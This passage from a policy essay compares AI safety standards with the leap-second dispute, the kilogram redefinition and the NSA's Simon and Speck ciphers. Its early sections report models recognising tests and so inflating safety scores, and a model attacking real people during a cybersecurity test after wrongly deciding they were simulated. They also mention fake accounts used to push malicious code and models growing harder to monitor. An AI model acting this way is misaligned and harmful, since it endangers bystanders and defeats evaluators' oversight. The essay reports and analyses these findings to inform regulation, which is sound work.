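If its successor recognises 90 percent of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is:

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

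The score has improved by more than half, although customers who use the two models for real work would see no difference.

Evaluators cannot simply add a correction for a model's awareness of being tested, because that awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

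Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might have noticed that they were being evaluated. The two organisations disagreed even though both are competent and had similar results.

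Researchers have some ways of separating these explanations. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being evaluated reduced it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. A standard could therefore require evaluators to test a model under several beliefs about its situation and report all the results, though the leap second dispute offers no precedent for this.

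### Incentives, checking and speed

Companies largely follow UTC without being forced to, because even one that dislikes it needs to exchange data with everyone else. A limit on AI capability creates the opposite incentive. If most developers respect it, one that exceeds it may win their customers. OpenAI complained of losing ground when it alone paused its most capable models in September 2026. The comparison with TCP/IP has the same weakness, since a computer that used different protocols could not have communicated with the rest of the network.

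Some AI standards are more like UTC, in that companies benefit from using the same one. Companies would all save money if governments accepted the same test report, and a shared incident-reporting format is more useful when more companies use it. The leap second is a better guide to these standards than to limits on what developers may build.

Compliance is also much easier to check for time than for AI. Anyone with a satellite receiver can check within minutes whether a clock agrees with UTC. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, and an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission or a legal order to examine it. Governments may fear that a thorough inspection would expose military abilities or trade secrets. Models are also getting harder to monitor in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate that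 several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The pace of change in AI makes both problems worse. UT1−UTC normally changes by less than a second a year, so a committee that meets twice a year can keep up. peralice's experiment followed an earlier post about models that often kept cheating even when it was obvious they were being tested. A model that reacted differently appeared four days later.

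### The kilogram

One dispute cannot show which of its features are typical. The CGPM redefined the kilogram in 2018 without a comparable struggle, although it works by consensus and the whole world uses the unit.

The kilogram used to be defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. CGPM (2018) recalls that in 2011 the member states unanimously adopted a plan to define the units through constants of nature once certain conditions were met. They confirmed the conditions in 2014. In November 2018, with the conditions met, the delegates voted one by one in Versailles, and none voted against. NIST's *Historic Vote Ties Kilogram and Other Units to Natural Constants* reports that 54 countries voted.

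The main conditions were that independent laboratories obtain consistent and sufficiently precise values for the Planck constant, the quantity that would define the new kilogram. They used two quite different methods, balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force and counting the atoms in an almost perfect sphere of silicon. Early results disagreed, so the physicists kept working until the results agreed.

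The states waited seven years after adopting the plan, but everyone knew which findings they were waiting for. A government that doubted the change could look at the latest results. The ITU's postponements also had deadlines, but there was no list of findings that would have obliged anyone to decide.

Metrologists are using the same method for a new definition of the second. The CCTF aims to decide in 2030 if specialists agree on the preferred option and the mandatory criteria are met. In March 2026 Dimarcq told the CIPM that one of the criteria, the contribution of newer optical clocks to TAI, was not yet at the required level but was improving.

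The kilogram was also an easier case than the leap second because physicists chose the value of the constant so that the new kilogram would match the old one, and nobody had to replace a shop scale or rewrite a contract. Ending leap seconds changes what UTC means to anyone who used it in place of UT1. A limit on AI would change much more, so governments should not expect a unanimous vote for one.

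The method is still useful, because states could decide that a test will become binding once several independent laboratories, using different techniques, get consistent results for the same model. The joint tests run by the government institutes are still far from producing such results. Physicists also had a constant that stayed the same while they improved their instruments, but AI models change, so evaluators would have to show that a test still worked on models developed after it.

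### Simon and Speck

The history of the encryption methods Simon and Speck is less reassuring. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed them for small devices with little computing power and published them in 2013. The next year the American national body proposed them for an international standard to an ISO and IEC committee that works under much the same rules as SC 42.

Many of the committee's experts distrusted the sponsor, the NSA. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, from the Berlin business school ESMT, explains that the public had recently learned of an NSA back door in an earlier standard. The agency had also published the ciphers without the usual security analysis or an explanation of the design. NSA employees then edited the draft, so they were responsible for answering objections to their own work.

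The NSA released an explanation in 2017, but it mostly cited research by outsiders. The experts used it to check the safety margin, the share of a cipher's repeated scrambling steps that no known attack could break. The NSA put the margin above 25 percent for every version, but the experts calculated no more than about 18 percent for any version of Speck. The NSA said in a paper for the working group that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher. But at a meeting in October 2017, its staff refused to say whether the agency had known in 2013 about the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others.

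The national bodies voted three times:

| Ballot | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The second ballot passed the two-thirds mark at which the committee could have declared a consensus, but the committee ordered another draft because the unanswered questions had sustained serious opposition. In April 2018 the countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted eight to four, with four abstentions, to cancel the project. They stated that this was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. The current standard, as described in StandICT.eu's *Information security — Lightweight cryptography — Part 2*, contains three other ciphers.

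The proposal failed because of distrust, but the NSA's refusals did much to sustain that distrust. A sponsor with the same history might have succeeded if it had fully explained its design at the start. The consensus rule also did its job by stopping a text that many qualified people could not check, and they had other ciphers to use in the meantime.

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO nevertheless published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, the kind that shops attach to goods. The sponsor had succeeded in one part of the organisation after the ciphers were rejected in another. Moving the leap second question to the CGPM helped to end a deadlock, but changing forums can also let a sponsor avoid its most demanding critics.

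AI tests are more like ciphers than time scales. Secrecy damaged the American leap second proposal, but anyone could do the arithmetic on UT1−UTC, and a limit of 3,600 seconds cannot contain a back door. The author of an AI test may know how an unsafe system could pass it. Part of the test may also have to stay secret, in which case the author could not answer every question in public. If American officials, Chinese officials or a leading developer wrote one alone, the others would have the same reasons for suspicion that the experts had in Wuhan.

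### What the delay cost and what it achieved

How much harm came from the delay in ending leap seconds depends on which proposal one thinks the ITU should have accepted. The American text of 2004 would have stopped them in December 2007, avoiding the four that caused software faults between 2008 and 2016. The draft that went to the 2012 assembly would have ended them at the start of 2018. There have been no leap seconds since 2016, so rejecting that draft caused no extra ones, but it left companies preparing for the next one and, from about 2020, left everyone with the risk of a negative leap second.

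The delay gave governments time to change their minds. Britain dropped its opposition, Russia began to modernise its satellites, and the measurement institutes consulted users in every region. Specialists also discovered that the Earth's rotation had sped up, which nobody could have told the ITU in 2004.

Much of the time was wasted, however. Most of the useful consultation took place after 2020, although Seaman had called for it in 2011. The delay produced a better-supported decision, but the limit the states finally adopted, one hour, was the one the Americans had proposed at the beginning.

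If governments postponed a decision on AI for eight years, as the radio conference did with leap seconds in 2015, they would return to it at the end of 2034. Developers would have replaced today's models many times by then, and no common test would have applied in the meantime. The harm could also be much more serious. Engineers repaired the Linux and Cloudflare faults within hours or days, but a software update could not reverse the effects of a biological weapon.

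Setting a standard too quickly also has risks. If states had adopted a binding test in 2024, newer models might now pass it by recognising that they are being tested. A company whose model passed could then cite the result in court, as a company in Europe can cite its compliance with a harmonised standard. A bad test might be worse than none if it led governments to stop looking for problems.

One way to avoid both dangers is to begin with what people can already measure. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for ISO-like standards alongside AI laws, proposes a "minimum viable" set of measures that every jurisdiction could compare. The set covers bias, the origin of training data, and the energy a model uses, measured with a fixed task, hardware and procedure. The energy measure is about as close as AI comes to UT1, and laboratories could probably agree on it soon. But a model's electricity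 use doesn't show whether it would help someone attack a power station, and governments might be tempted to regulate only what is easy to measure.

Some delay in limiting dangerous AI abilities seems unavoidable, because the measurements are not ready. The redefinition of the kilogram suggests how to keep that delay from becoming open-ended. If states postpone a limit until independent laboratories can get the same result on the same model, outsiders can see each year how close the laboratories have come. If they postpone it for "further studies", as the ITU did with the leap second, a government that dislikes the limit can always ask for another study.
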